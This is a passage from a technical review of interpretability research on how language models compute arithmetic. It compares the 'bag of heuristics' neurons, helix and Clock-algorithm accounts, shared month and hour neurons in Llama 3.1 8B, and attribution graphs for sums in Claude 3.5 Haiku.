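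The example doesn't explain how the neuron's weights combine 226 and 68, which is the difficult part. A neuron that fires for results from 150 to 180 can respond to 226 − 68 only if some of the subtraction has already happened in its inputs or happens in the neuron itself. The classification describes only when the neuron fires and which numbers it supports, so if a mechanism is a series of steps, this explanation is still missing some of the intermediate ones.

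### Removing neurons by type and by prompt

Nikankin and colleagues tested the sorted neurons with two ablation experiments. In one, they took a heuristic such as "the first operand is even" and set the activations of all its neurons to zero. They then measured accuracy on 100 sums that fit the heuristic and 100 that don't, all of which the intact model answers correctly. Accuracy on the matching sums fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. For most heuristics, accuracy fell less on the other sums.

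Even for matching sums, the model still answered about two thirds correctly. The researchers say this is because a neuron may respond to only some of the sums that fit its label, and because several other heuristics contribute to every sum. In the invented example, deleting the neuron for even results leaves 158 with three points, tied with 153 and still ahead of 156 and 168.

The other experiment starts from a single sum, "226 - 68 =". The researchers listed every heuristic that the operands and the result satisfy, and ablated the neurons with the highest classification scores in those heuristics. As a control, they removed the same number of random neurons from heuristics that the sum doesn't satisfy. Removing the matching neurons reduced accuracy far more in all four models. This is a good test of the labels because the researchers chose the neurons based on the operands and the result,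 without looking at what each neuron did on that sum.

The ablation is a weaker test of how the neurons work together. Neurons whose labels don't fit a sum are probably close to inactive on it, so setting them to zero would change little. A stricter control would remove neurons that are equally active on the sum but have no matching label. Parts of one regular rule can also each be necessary for only some of the prompts, as with the N_t neurons for comparing years. So the experiments show that the labels predict which sums a neuron helps with, but not that the model has many separate rules.

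### Why some answers are wrong

Llama 3 8B is good at these sums but not perfect. The accuracies that Nikankin and colleagues report for the four models vary widely:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

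The division scores flatter the two older models, since half of the permitted divisions have the answer 0.

The researchers compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers by Llama 3 8B. On average, the sums with wrong answers had more associated neurons, which suggests that the errors don't arise because too few heuristics apply to a sum. The researchers then estimated the total contribution of these neurons to the logit of the right answer, and it was slightly higher for the sums that the model got right. They conclude that the heuristics fail mainly because they promote the right answer too weakly.

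The evidence for this is weak, though it may be true. A slight difference between two groups of 50 could easily have other causes. The total also measures only support for the right answer, but the model outputs whichever number has the highest logit, so it still gets a sum wrong if the right answer has plenty of support and a neighbouring number has more. It would be more useful to compare support for the right answer with support for the answer the model gave, and to see which neurons account for the difference.

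### Heuristics during training

A model could learn a bag of heuristics early in training and keep using it, or it could first learn some other method and fall back on heuristics later. Nikankin and colleagues investigated this in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies saved during training. The researchers examined copies at intervals of 10,000 steps, from step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000. They started at step 23,000 because it was the first at which they considered the model's arithmetic good.

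The final heuristics appeared gradually. At each earlier training step, some neurons already had their final labels, and their share grew as training continued. Other heuristic neurons later lost their role, but they mattered less. On average, the neurons that kept their labels accounted for 79% of what all the heuristic neurons contributed at a given step. The researchers also repeated the ablation for individual sums. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every step they tested, so it is unlikely that an independent method was producing the answers.

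However, this history comes from a model that ends up with 4% accuracy on subtraction, and it covers only the sums that each copy got right. It also leaves out the steps before 23,000, when Pythia was first learning to do arithmetic. A stronger model might go through the same stages and then develop something more regular. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 70B has a more sophisticated set of heuristics than the smaller models, but they had no copies from its training to examine.

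### How reliable the labels are

The figure of 91% classified neurons is strong support for the list of heuristics only if the test is hard to pass. For "result from 150 to 180", a neuron with random activations would match about 9% of the sums that fit the heuristic, so 60% is a demanding threshold. For "the first operand is even", about half of all sums fit, and the same neuron would match about half of those, so the threshold is only ten points above chance. The researchers chose 60% after estimating by hand how many neurons the procedure misclassified, but a separate threshold for each heuristic would be more convincing. A neuron also has many chances to fit some heuristic, because the list includes so many ranges, remainders and digit patterns.

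The list may also omit real patterns, because it contains only those that people noticed. Its parameters are set at fixed intervals, so a neuron that responds to results from 105 to 205 gets the label "100 to 200". Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they may be imposing human concepts on the model.

Changing the wording of the problem is another way to test the labels. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, posed the same calculations to three Llama 3 models as plain arithmetic, Python code and word problems. Llama 3 8B solved 96.9% of the multiplications in code, 75.4% in plain arithmetic and 65.3% in word problems. The researchers identified the important neurons for each format separately, then selected those common to all three. Removing these shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while keeping only them, out of all the MLP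 neurons in the later layers, preserved most of it.

But the labels of these shared neurons were less stable. On average, only 30.6% of them had exactly the same labels in all three formats, ranging from 53.9% for addition to 20.1% for multiplication. Partial agreement was much higher, with an average Jaccard index of 0.75 between the labels in two formats. Some of the disagreement must come from the threshold, since a neuron that scores 0.61 in one format and 0.59 in another loses the label in the second. It is unclear how much of the rest reflects a real change in what the neurons do.

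Naganna and colleagues also studied calculations that Llama 3 8B got right as word problems or code but wrong as plain sums. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of the failed multiplications. They conclude that failures in one format come mostly from wrong activations in a shared circuit, not from a different circuit. But because both runs have the same correct answer, the activations copied from later layers may already contain it. The result therefore shows that the formats share the neurons that write the answer, but the earlier steps could still differ.

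### Digits as a common description

Many of the heuristics can be described in terms of the result's digits. For example, a result that leaves remainder 4 when divided by 5 ends in 4 or 9, and a result from 900 to 999 has 9 as its hundreds digit. Baeumel and colleagues therefore suggest that heuristic neurons may partly be parts of a more orderly system, in which separate groups of neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits. In a small sample, they found a neuron for even results in the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group.

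They tested the groups by patching. For example, the model calculates "347 + 231 =", which is 578, but the units group gets its activations from "261 + 512 =", which is 773. If the group controls only the last digit, the answer should become 573. In Llama 3 8B, patching produced the expected mix of digits in 51% of additions for the units group, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were lower in Llama 3 70B, from 15% to 33.5%. Other mixes gained comparatively little probability, so the groups seem to be fairly specific. They are also large, with about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B belonging to one of them, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

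Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, independently found neurons for digits using a different search method. They traced how neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct influence each other when the model adds numbers up to 99. A neuron in layer 21 responds to the units digit of the sum, and one in layer 28 responds to the tens digit.

Some neurons do not fit a digit-by-digit account, though. In Llama 3 8B, one subtraction neuron responds to results that are multiples of 8 and strongly promotes 192, 384 and 288. Multiples of 8 cannot be identified from any single digit. The multiplication neuron for multiples of 13 fits digit-by-digit arithmetic even less well, and Baeumel and colleagues did not study multiplication.

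Carrying is also a problem for this account. Baeumel and colleagues patched the units group in "347 + 231 =" with activations from "347 + 415 =", whose units add up to 12 and so carry a 1 to the tens. The patch mostly raised the probability of 572, where only the units digit changes, and had much less effect on 582, which includes the carry. They infer that the model handles carries elsewhere. But they had selected the neurons using only sums without carries, so their groups could easily have missed those that handle carrying.

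### A small set of neurons that adds

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that many simple neurons can carry out one rule. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and found that it first calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. When they patched activations from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14.

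They identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, that contribute to this calculation for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%. Ablating all the other MLP neurons in the layer instead reduced accuracy only to 86%, with most of the loss on sums of two large numbers. The rest of the model was intact in both cases, so the 28 neurons are sufficient for layer 18's contribution, but not for addition as a whole.

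Each neuron responds to the sum at regular intervals, such as every 2, 5 or 10, and neurons with the same interval together indicate where the sum falls within it (the next section explains the geometry). Two of the neurons distinguish odd from even. When the researchers ablated only these two on the months task, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. Under the classification procedure, both would probably count as modulo heuristics. But a single description seems to cover the whole set, with only the interval changing between groups. Judged by how much the description has to grow, the set is closer to one rule than to a collection of tricks.

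Feucht and colleagues also began to explain the middle step of the mechanism, where the model combines the two numbers. Each neuron in this model multiplies two readings of its input. For one neuron on the hours task, one reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other responds when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5. Their product depends on both numbers, so the neuron can use it to combine them. On plain additions, both readings of all 28 neurons already depend on both operands, so the model may start combining them earlier.

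This doesn't refute the bag of heuristics, because the 28 neurons are all in one layer and the experiments cover only addition, with operands up to 100. The selection also favoured neurons with a strong effect along the directions that encode the sum, so it may have missed neurons with less regular effects. To check their method, Shilov and colleagues ranked the neurons of layer 18 by their estimated influence on the answers to plain additions. The top 40 included only 17 of the 28, so even within one layer of one model, the list of addition neurons depends on the method used to find them.

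### Models that write one digit at a time

The usual written method for addition goes from right to left, one digit at a time, but a model that writes "158" as a single token cannot write down the intermediate steps. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that studying models with one token per digit might lead to different conclusions.

Baeumel and colleagues examined one such model, Gemma 2 9B, just before it writes the first digit of a three-digit result. Between 70% and 90% of the MLP neurons in its later layers distinguish calculations in the hundreds place. The group for the tens is large in only a few layers, and there is no group for the units. This makes sense, since the model can work out the later digits when it gets to them. It also means that the mechanism for a sum differs from digit to digit, even when the operands stay the same.

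But the first digit may depend on the last. The sum 142 + 255 is 397 and 147 + 255 is 402, so whether the result begins with 3 or 4 depends on the units digits. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, trained classifiers to read each digit of the result from the model's internal state while it writes the first. In Gemma and Mistral, which use one token per digit, accuracy for the units digit stayed below 24% in every layer, while the tens digit was easier to read. In Llama 3 all the digits were readable. The researchers suggest that Gemma and Mistral look only one digit ahead, which works unless a carry has to pass through two places. A classifier can miss information that a model stores in another form, but this explanation clearly predicts which sums should fail.

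Suitable training can bring a transformer closer to the written method, though smaller digits alone don't produce it. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model, trained only on multiplication, that develops an explicit internal representation of the carry. Its training text has a space before each digit of the answer, and the model stores the incoming carry at that position. The paper argues that this is compatible with the findings on heuristics, because those come from large general-purpose models that were never trained on text that required systematic carrying.

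## Fitting number representations: one addition method under many neurons?

A label such as "result from 150 to 180" describes one neuron, so a few thousand labelled neurons can look like many separate tricks. Some researchers instead look for one formula that fits all the vectors a model uses for numbers. If every number has the same geometric form and each neuron works on one part of that form, a single method of addition could account for neurons that seem unrelated when examined one at a time.

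### Rough size and exact remainders

An early version of this idea appears in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7% of new questions correctly. They then applied the logit lens after each of its 48 layers. Between layers 20 and 30, the top prediction was usually wrong but often within 10 of the answer, so the model seems to compute a sum approximately before computing it exactly.

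The scores that single blocks give to the possible answers rise and fall at regular intervals. For 15 + 93, the MLP block in layer 33 gives higher scores to even numbers, and the one in layer 45 gives higher scores to numbers ending in 8. A Fourier transform rewrites these scores as a sum of waves, each with its own *period*, the distance after which it repeats. The long waves narrow the answer only to numbers of roughly the right size. Among the short waves, the strongest had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Adding up the five strongest waves in the model's final scores was enough to single out 108.

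To test whether the model needs these waves, the researchers removed either the long ones or the short ones (periods up to about 10) from the outputs of the blocks. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Blocks | Without long waves | Without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

As expected, without the long waves in the MLP blocks, the model's errors were 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still correct. Without the short waves in the attention blocks, its errors were less than 6. Across the test set as a whole, this model therefore seems to perform the same two tasks, estimating the sum's size and finding its remainder, although averages could hide exceptions.

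A network can learn to add without this method. The same model trained on addition from scratch reached 94.4% accuracy without strong short waves, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2 small trained from scratch reached only 54%, but with number vectors taken from the pre-trained model it reached 100% in all five runs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the waves come from training on ordinary text. They also found them in GPT-J and Phi-2, which had no extra training and were given only four solved examples in the prompt.

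### What a peak in the spectrum can show

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with four of the same authors, warns against inferring a method from such waves. It reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of every pre-trained model examined, and even in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text.

A peak at period 10 shows only that, on average, numbers with different last digits have different vectors. If numbers with the same last digit also differ greatly, the groups for different digits overlap. The researchers trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTM's vectors had the stronger period-10 wave, but a linear classifier could read the last digit from them no better than chance. With the transformer's vectors, it scored 85 on a scale from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect.

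Pre-trained transformers of very different sizes pass this test almost perfectly, so their number vectors contain usable remainders. But a model may contain information that it doesn't use when it adds, so the case for a common method depends on interventions.

### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, intervened on the number vectors of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used all 10,000 additions with operands from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% of them correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Nikankin and colleagues used operands up to 300, so the two studies partly cover different sums. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B did far worse in that study.

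Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model's vector for a number a is approximately

a·u + Σ [cos(2πa/T)·v_T + sin(2πa/T)·w_T], summed over T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here u, v_T and w_T are vectors that are the same for every number. The first term places the numbers along a line. Each cosine and sine pair places them on a circle, which they go round once every T steps. A line and one circle make a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also use that name for the version with four circles. The formula has nine functions of a, but the sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number, so only eight contribute. They took the periods 2, 5 and 10 from peaks in GPT-J's spectrum, and chose 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

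### Adding by turning

With numbers in this form, a model can add by adding angles, as when the hand of a clock moves on by a few hours. This is the "Clock" algorithm, which other researchers had first proposed for small transformers. On the period-10 circle, each unit takes up 36 degrees. The number 27 is at 252 degrees (after two full turns) and 46 is at 216 degrees (after four). Together they make 468 degrees, or one full turn and 108 degrees. Since 108 / 36 = 3, the sum ends in 3. The other circles work in the same way:

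| Period | Degrees per unit | 27 | 46 | Sum of angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 180 | 0 | 180 | odd |
| 5 | 72 | 144 | 72 | 216 | remainder 3 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 36 | 252 | 216 | 108 | last digit 3 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 97.2 | 165.6 | 262.8 | 73 |

The period-100 circle points to 73 by itself, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would give 72 or 74. On the circles with shorter periods, neighbouring numbers are at least 36 degrees apart. The linear term distinguishes 73 from 173, which occupy the same place on all four circles.

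Adding along a line would be simpler, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found it inaccurate. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), yet adding along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself got over 80% right. Even slight noise is enough to move a point on the line to the next number.

The Clock algorithm has no carrying step. In 27 + 46, the units add to 13, but the tens need no correction because both whole numbers are on the period-100 circle. If a model adds this way, it uses the same steps for sums with and without a carry.

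### Patching in the fitted vectors

To check whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a prompt with a different first operand and replaced that operand's vector with the value the formula gives for the original one. They then measured how much the logit of the original answer rose, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. For comparison, they patched in the real vector and an approximation from nine principal components. They repeated this for five tasks in which only a varies. The results at the best layer were:

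| Task | Real vector | Nine principal components | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, without the remainder | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| x in "x − a = 0" | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the helix recovers about 86% of the effect of the real vector, clearly more than the principal components. A polynomial with the same number of terms reached only 3.09. The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fit. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the helix doesn't work just because the formula is flexible enough to fit anything. Removing the helix's directions from the vector did about as much damage as removing the whole vector.

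The other rows suggest that the operator matters. For subtraction, the helix does nearly as well as the real vector. For division, multiplication and the equation, it does worse than the principal components. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that these three tasks may use additional structure in the number vectors.

GPT-J's method may also depend on the size of the numbers. Its number vectors jump sharply at 100 along their main direction of variation, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. So even if GPT-J uses one method for all sums below 200, we can't assume that it uses the same method for "226 - 68 =".

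### Building the sum in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark then looked for the parts of GPT-J that carry out the Clock algorithm. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both operands to the position of "=". The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 appear to build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the answer tokens. A helix of a + b fits the outputs of the earlier blocks increasingly well up to layer 18, and these outputs affect the answer mostly through later blocks. From layer 19, more of the effect is direct.

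At some layers, patching in a nine-function helix of a + b at the "=" position worked better than patching in 27 principal components. This comparison somewhat favors the helix because its inputs include the true sum, whereas principal components capture whatever varies most, which may include differences between problems with the same sum, such as 27 + 46 and 30 + 43.

The same formula also describes many single neurons. The researchers selected 4,587 neurons, about 1% of GPT-J's total. With all other neurons fixed at their average values, these are enough for the model to solve 80% of the prompts. The researchers fitted each neuron's input with linear terms and waves in a, b and a + b, using the same four periods. Replacing the real inputs with these fits preserved about 75% of the performance. That is a good result for so many neurons, but each fit has 27 adjustable numbers. The result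 shows that the neurons respond to sums in a regular way, but not that one neuron's pattern can be predicted from another's.

The crucial step is still missing. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLP blocks turn two helices into one. Adding angles requires multiplication, as in the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

For 27 and 46 on the period-10 circle, this gives (−0.31)(−0.81) − (−0.95)(−0.59) = −0.31, which is the cosine of 108 degrees. The researchers suspect that GPT-J does something like this, but they haven't observed it.

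A helix for the sum shows how the model represents the result, but it is much weaker evidence about how the model added. The model could reach 73 by another method, including a bag of heuristics, and still store it in the same form as every other number. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the helix compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm, which seems too strong. They acknowledge elsewhere that the Clock may be only one of several methods, especially in Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix of a + b fits less well.

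### Shared neurons for months, weekdays and hours

Feucht and colleagues' work on Llama 3.1 8B fills part of this gap. The model uses the same 28 neurons in layer 18, introduced in the previous section, for both plain sums and questions such as "What month is six months after August?", for which it first adds 6 and 8.

To find where the model adds, the researchers searched for a small set of directions at the last position that carries one quantity, such as the starting month. If a set does carry the starting month, swapping only these directions between two prompts changes the answer as though only that month had changed. Swapping the month this way worked well just before the MLP block in layer 18 and much less well just after it, where they could swap the answer instead. The block therefore seems to combine the two inputs. They found the same pattern for weekdays and hours. For plain additions,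 they could separate the operands only about 60% of the time even before the block, so some of the combining probably happens earlier.

They then selected the neurons whose output vectors overlap most with the directions for the result. They found 28 for plain addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All the month and weekday neurons, and all but one of the hours neurons, are also among the 28 addition neurons. On questions that look ahead by no more than one full cycle, removing those 28 reduced accuracy from 81% to 37% for months, from 92% to 41% for weekdays and from 93% to 51% for hours.

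The neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. None of these is the natural period of months (12), weekdays (7) or hours (24). Each neuron adds an arrow to its group's circle. The arrow's direction is fixed, as for any MLP neuron, but several arrows can add up to one pointing in any direction if the neurons have suitable activations. For "four hours after 18:00", the arrows in the groups with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 add up to roughly the right angles for 22, while the neurons with periods 50 and 100 are almost inactive.

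This resembles the invented N_t neurons for comparing years. The months set and the addition set have a Jaccard index of 16 / 28, or 0.57, but the neurons missing from the months set are mostly those with long periods, which small sums don't need. The two neurons with period 100 matter only for plain addition. A researcher who compared the sets without knowing the periods might report a partly different mechanism.

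After the addition, the model must convert 14 into February on a months question, but it can output 14 directly in a plain sum. Its errors often occur in this conversion. Llama answered every months question correctly when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% when it fell in a later year. On the months questions it got wrong, patching the result of the addition into an ordinary sum still produced the correct number 63% of the time.

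Weekdays fit less well. Patching from plain additions to weekday questions gives sensible results only if Monday counts as 5 instead of 1, and Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

### Why large summands suffer

When Feucht and colleagues kept only the 28 neurons they had selected in layer 18, Llama lost accuracy mostly on additions of two large numbers. They suggest this happened because the threshold they had chosen by eye excluded some neurons with long periods, not because Llama uses another mechanism for large numbers.

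This is plausible because all six periods divide 100, so 73 and 173 have the same position on every circle. The sum of two large operands is usually above 100, and some other part of the model then has to supply the extra hundred. When the researchers patched "six months after August" into an addition, the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14, which is consistent with the hundred being supplied separately.

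However, the intact model also makes most of its mistakes on large numbers, and any damage may cause errors first where the model is already close to failing. The size of the errors would help distinguish between these explanations. If the damaged model answers 73 instead of 173, it is probably missing information about the hundreds, whereas errors of all sizes would suggest more general damage.

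Another test would be to lower the threshold. If this added neurons with a period of about 200 and restored the large sums, the description would need only one more number. The same rule would then apply to operands of any size, although which neurons matter would vary with size. If lowering the threshold instead added neurons that respond to particular combinations of large operands, there would be a good case for a second mechanism.

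### A complete account in small networks

Networks trained only on modular addition show how much more a full explanation would contain. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 23, where the result starts again from 0 on reaching 23. Each neuron's input and output weights follow a cosine with a single period, and the phase (the shift of the wave) in the output weights is twice the phase in the input weights. A neuron's period, phase and strength are therefore enough to predict what it does on every sum.

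He and colleagues could then calculate the combined effect of all the neurons. Each neuron raises the score of the right answer but also adds noise. If the phases in each group are spread evenly around the circle, most of the noise cancels out. Up to a common scale, the right answer gets a score of 10.5, twice each operand gets 4.75, and every other number gets −1. For 5 + 9, the network therefore scores 14 highest, followed by 10 and 18. This calculation assumes ideal spacing and a simplified activation function, but it covers every step from the inputs to the answer and predicts which wrong answers score highest.

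In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) found a counterpart to Llama's shared neurons in a two-layer transformer that adds modulo 59. The transformer uses the same MLP block whether the prompt gives the numbers directly or as variables with assigned values. When they isolated the route through this block, it gave the right result for 99.94% of all pairs. No one has isolated a route nearly this accurate for addition in a large language model.

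### One neuron, two descriptions

The same neuron can fit both the Clock algorithm and the bag of heuristics, the two camps into which *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides research on arithmetic. Suppose a neuron has period 10 and responds most strongly to sums that end in 3. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a heuristic neuron for results with remainder 3 when divided by 10, and both descriptions are correct. Likewise, a neuron with period 100 has a single broad peak between 0 and 99, so on small sums it looks like a range heuristic. Many of the labels in the bag of heuristics could therefore describe parts of one method.

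But the two accounts differ on how such a neuron should behave away from its peak. If the neuron follows a wave, its activation falls off gradually. An activation of 1 for sums ending in 3 would drop to 0.81 for those ending in 2 or 4, and to 0.31 for those ending in 1 or 5. A separate rule for sums ending in 3 would give no reason to expect this. The classification can't distinguish the two cases, because it is based only on which sums activate the neuron most.

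Waves also repeat, so a neuron with period 100 that responds to results from 150 to 180 should respond equally to results from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280. If the subtraction neuron with this range in Llama 3 8B is inactive for the other two ranges, no period of 100 or less can describe it, and "range" is the better label. The multiplication neuron for multiples of 13 responds at a regular interval, but that interval is not one of the periods researchers have found for addition. Extending the Fourier account to multiplication would probably require more than changing a few numbers.

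The size of GPT-J's errors is weak evidence about how it adds. When GPT-J gives a wrong number, more than 70% of the time it is off by exactly 10. If the correct answer is 73, the Clock algorithm could produce 63 or 83 because they share most of their positions on the circles with 73, but a heuristic for numbers ending in 3 could produce the same errors. Whether errors depend on carries is more informative. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when adding the units required a carry, which fits a method without a carrying step. This may change with longer numbers. According to *Close enough?* (2026), Wen and colleagues traced errors in ten-digit additions to a noisy internal signal for the carry.

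The most direct test is to change the circles and see whether the effect is the same on all prompts. Feucht and colleagues did this by finding directions for each period in plain additions and using them in the other tasks. In "four months after March", for example, they set the circles at layer 18 to the angles for 6 instead of 7, which should change the answer from July to June. On average this worked for months, weekdays and hours, so the tasks seem to share a representation of the sum. But the researchers had to enlarge the circles tenfold, and the results varied between prompts. For most target months, the change worked on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

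They take this as a sign that later layers partly override the change. Llama might instead depend on these neurons more for some questions than for others. Repeating the change in several layers at once, separately for the prompts that resisted it, could show which explanation is right.

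## Explaining individual sums

Averages over many prompts can hide differences between them, such as the one Feucht and colleagues found between two questions about January. Explaining one prompt at a time avoids this, but an explanation of 36 + 59 may not hold for 31 + 7. Some researchers therefore trace how a model computes a single sum, then check how well the explanation holds for other sums. Others propose several algorithms and test which sums each one fits.

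### How an attribution graph is built

An *attribution graph* maps the steps a model takes to produce one output token on one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the version that most later work uses. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the MLP neurons of the whole model with sparse features, much as Dunefsky and colleagues did for one MLP block of GPT-2. Each feature reads the running state at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest transcoder has 30 million features, with about 235 of them active on an average token.

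This *replacement model* is only an approximation. In a smaller 18-layer model, the best transcoder gave the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add "error nodes", which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce but are themselves unexplained. They also fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. The corrected version then gives the same output as the original model on that prompt, though the two may respond differently once something changes.

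Fixing the attention weights makes the direct influence of one feature on another easy to calculate:

influence of feature s on feature t = activation of s × connection weight from s to t

The total input to a feature is the sum of the influences on it, including those from error nodes and the prompt's tokens. The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers delete the nodes and connections that contribute little to the output. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then manually group features with similar roles.

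The graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the real one. To test it, the researchers reverse the sign of a group of features in the real model and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### The size and the last digit of 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", one path in the graph estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. Another path computes the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activating a feature for sums ending in 5. The later layers combine the two paths' results, and 95 fits both. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision.

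To find out what these features respond to, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums with operands from 0 to 99. An *operand plot* shows a feature's activation at "=" on the kind of grid that Nikankin and colleagues drew for neurons. The main types of feature have distinctive shapes:

| The feature responds to | Shape on the grid |
|---|---|
| an operand near 57 | one stripe |
| an operand ending in 9 | ten evenly spaced lines |
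| one operand ending in 6 and the other in 9 | regularly spaced points |
| a sum near 92 | one diagonal band |
| a sum ending in 5 | parallel diagonals, ten apart |

Ameisen and colleagues call features like the one for 6 and 9 *lookup table features*, because each holds one entry of the single-digit addition table. If the feature for 6 and 9 responds to the two digits in either order, it is active on 200 of the 10,000 sums.

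The features need this intermediate step because each one adds up separate contributions from the two operands and is active if the total is high enough. Suppose a feature responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. These sums use the same four numbers in the same positions as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature's inputs for the two pairs of sums add up to the same amount. At least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must therefore activate the feature too, although neither makes 5. So a feature can't detect "the sum is 5" directly from the operands, but it can from the outputs of features for particular pairs.

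This limit applies to any transcoder with such features, even if the model it imitates doesn't have it. For example, a transcoder trained on Llama 3.1 8B might show a lookup table where the model's own neurons multiply. In a joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, and give the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found as an example. So the lack of a helix in the graph is little evidence against the Clock algorithm. But some of Haiku's features, such as those for numbers beginning with 9 or 95, aren't well described as waves.

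### Suppressing one path at a time

Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by suppressing parts of each. Suppressing the features for the final 6 of 36 also suppressed the features for "6 and 9" and for sums ending in 5, but mostly did not affect those for sums near 92. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 of 59 instead gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so the 98 is not good evidence that the model adds the remaining digit to itself. Suppressing the features for the rough size of either operand disrupted the size estimate but did not affect the last-digit path.

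When the researchers suppressed only the lookup features for 6 and 9, the model spread its probability over a range of about five numbers. The method needs roughly this precision, because if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the true sum is the closest number with the right last digit. An estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so the answer is 95, but an estimate of 89 would lead to 85.

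A model that adds in this way doesn't need a separate carrying step, but its size estimate must still reflect the carry. The operands in 30 + 55 = 85 and 36 + 59 = 95 have the same tens digits, so a path that read only those digits would give the same estimate for both. The estimate must also use some information about the units, and it can do this in the same way whether or not they add up to at least 10.

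The interventions are fairly crude. Setting a feature to the negative of its usual activation may put the model in a state that never occurs naturally. The researchers also generally chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. The interventions give good evidence that the two paths are largely separate, but they can't confirm every connection in the graph.

### The same features outside sums

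The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit addition. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model has to predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 ends at minute 45. They also found it in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

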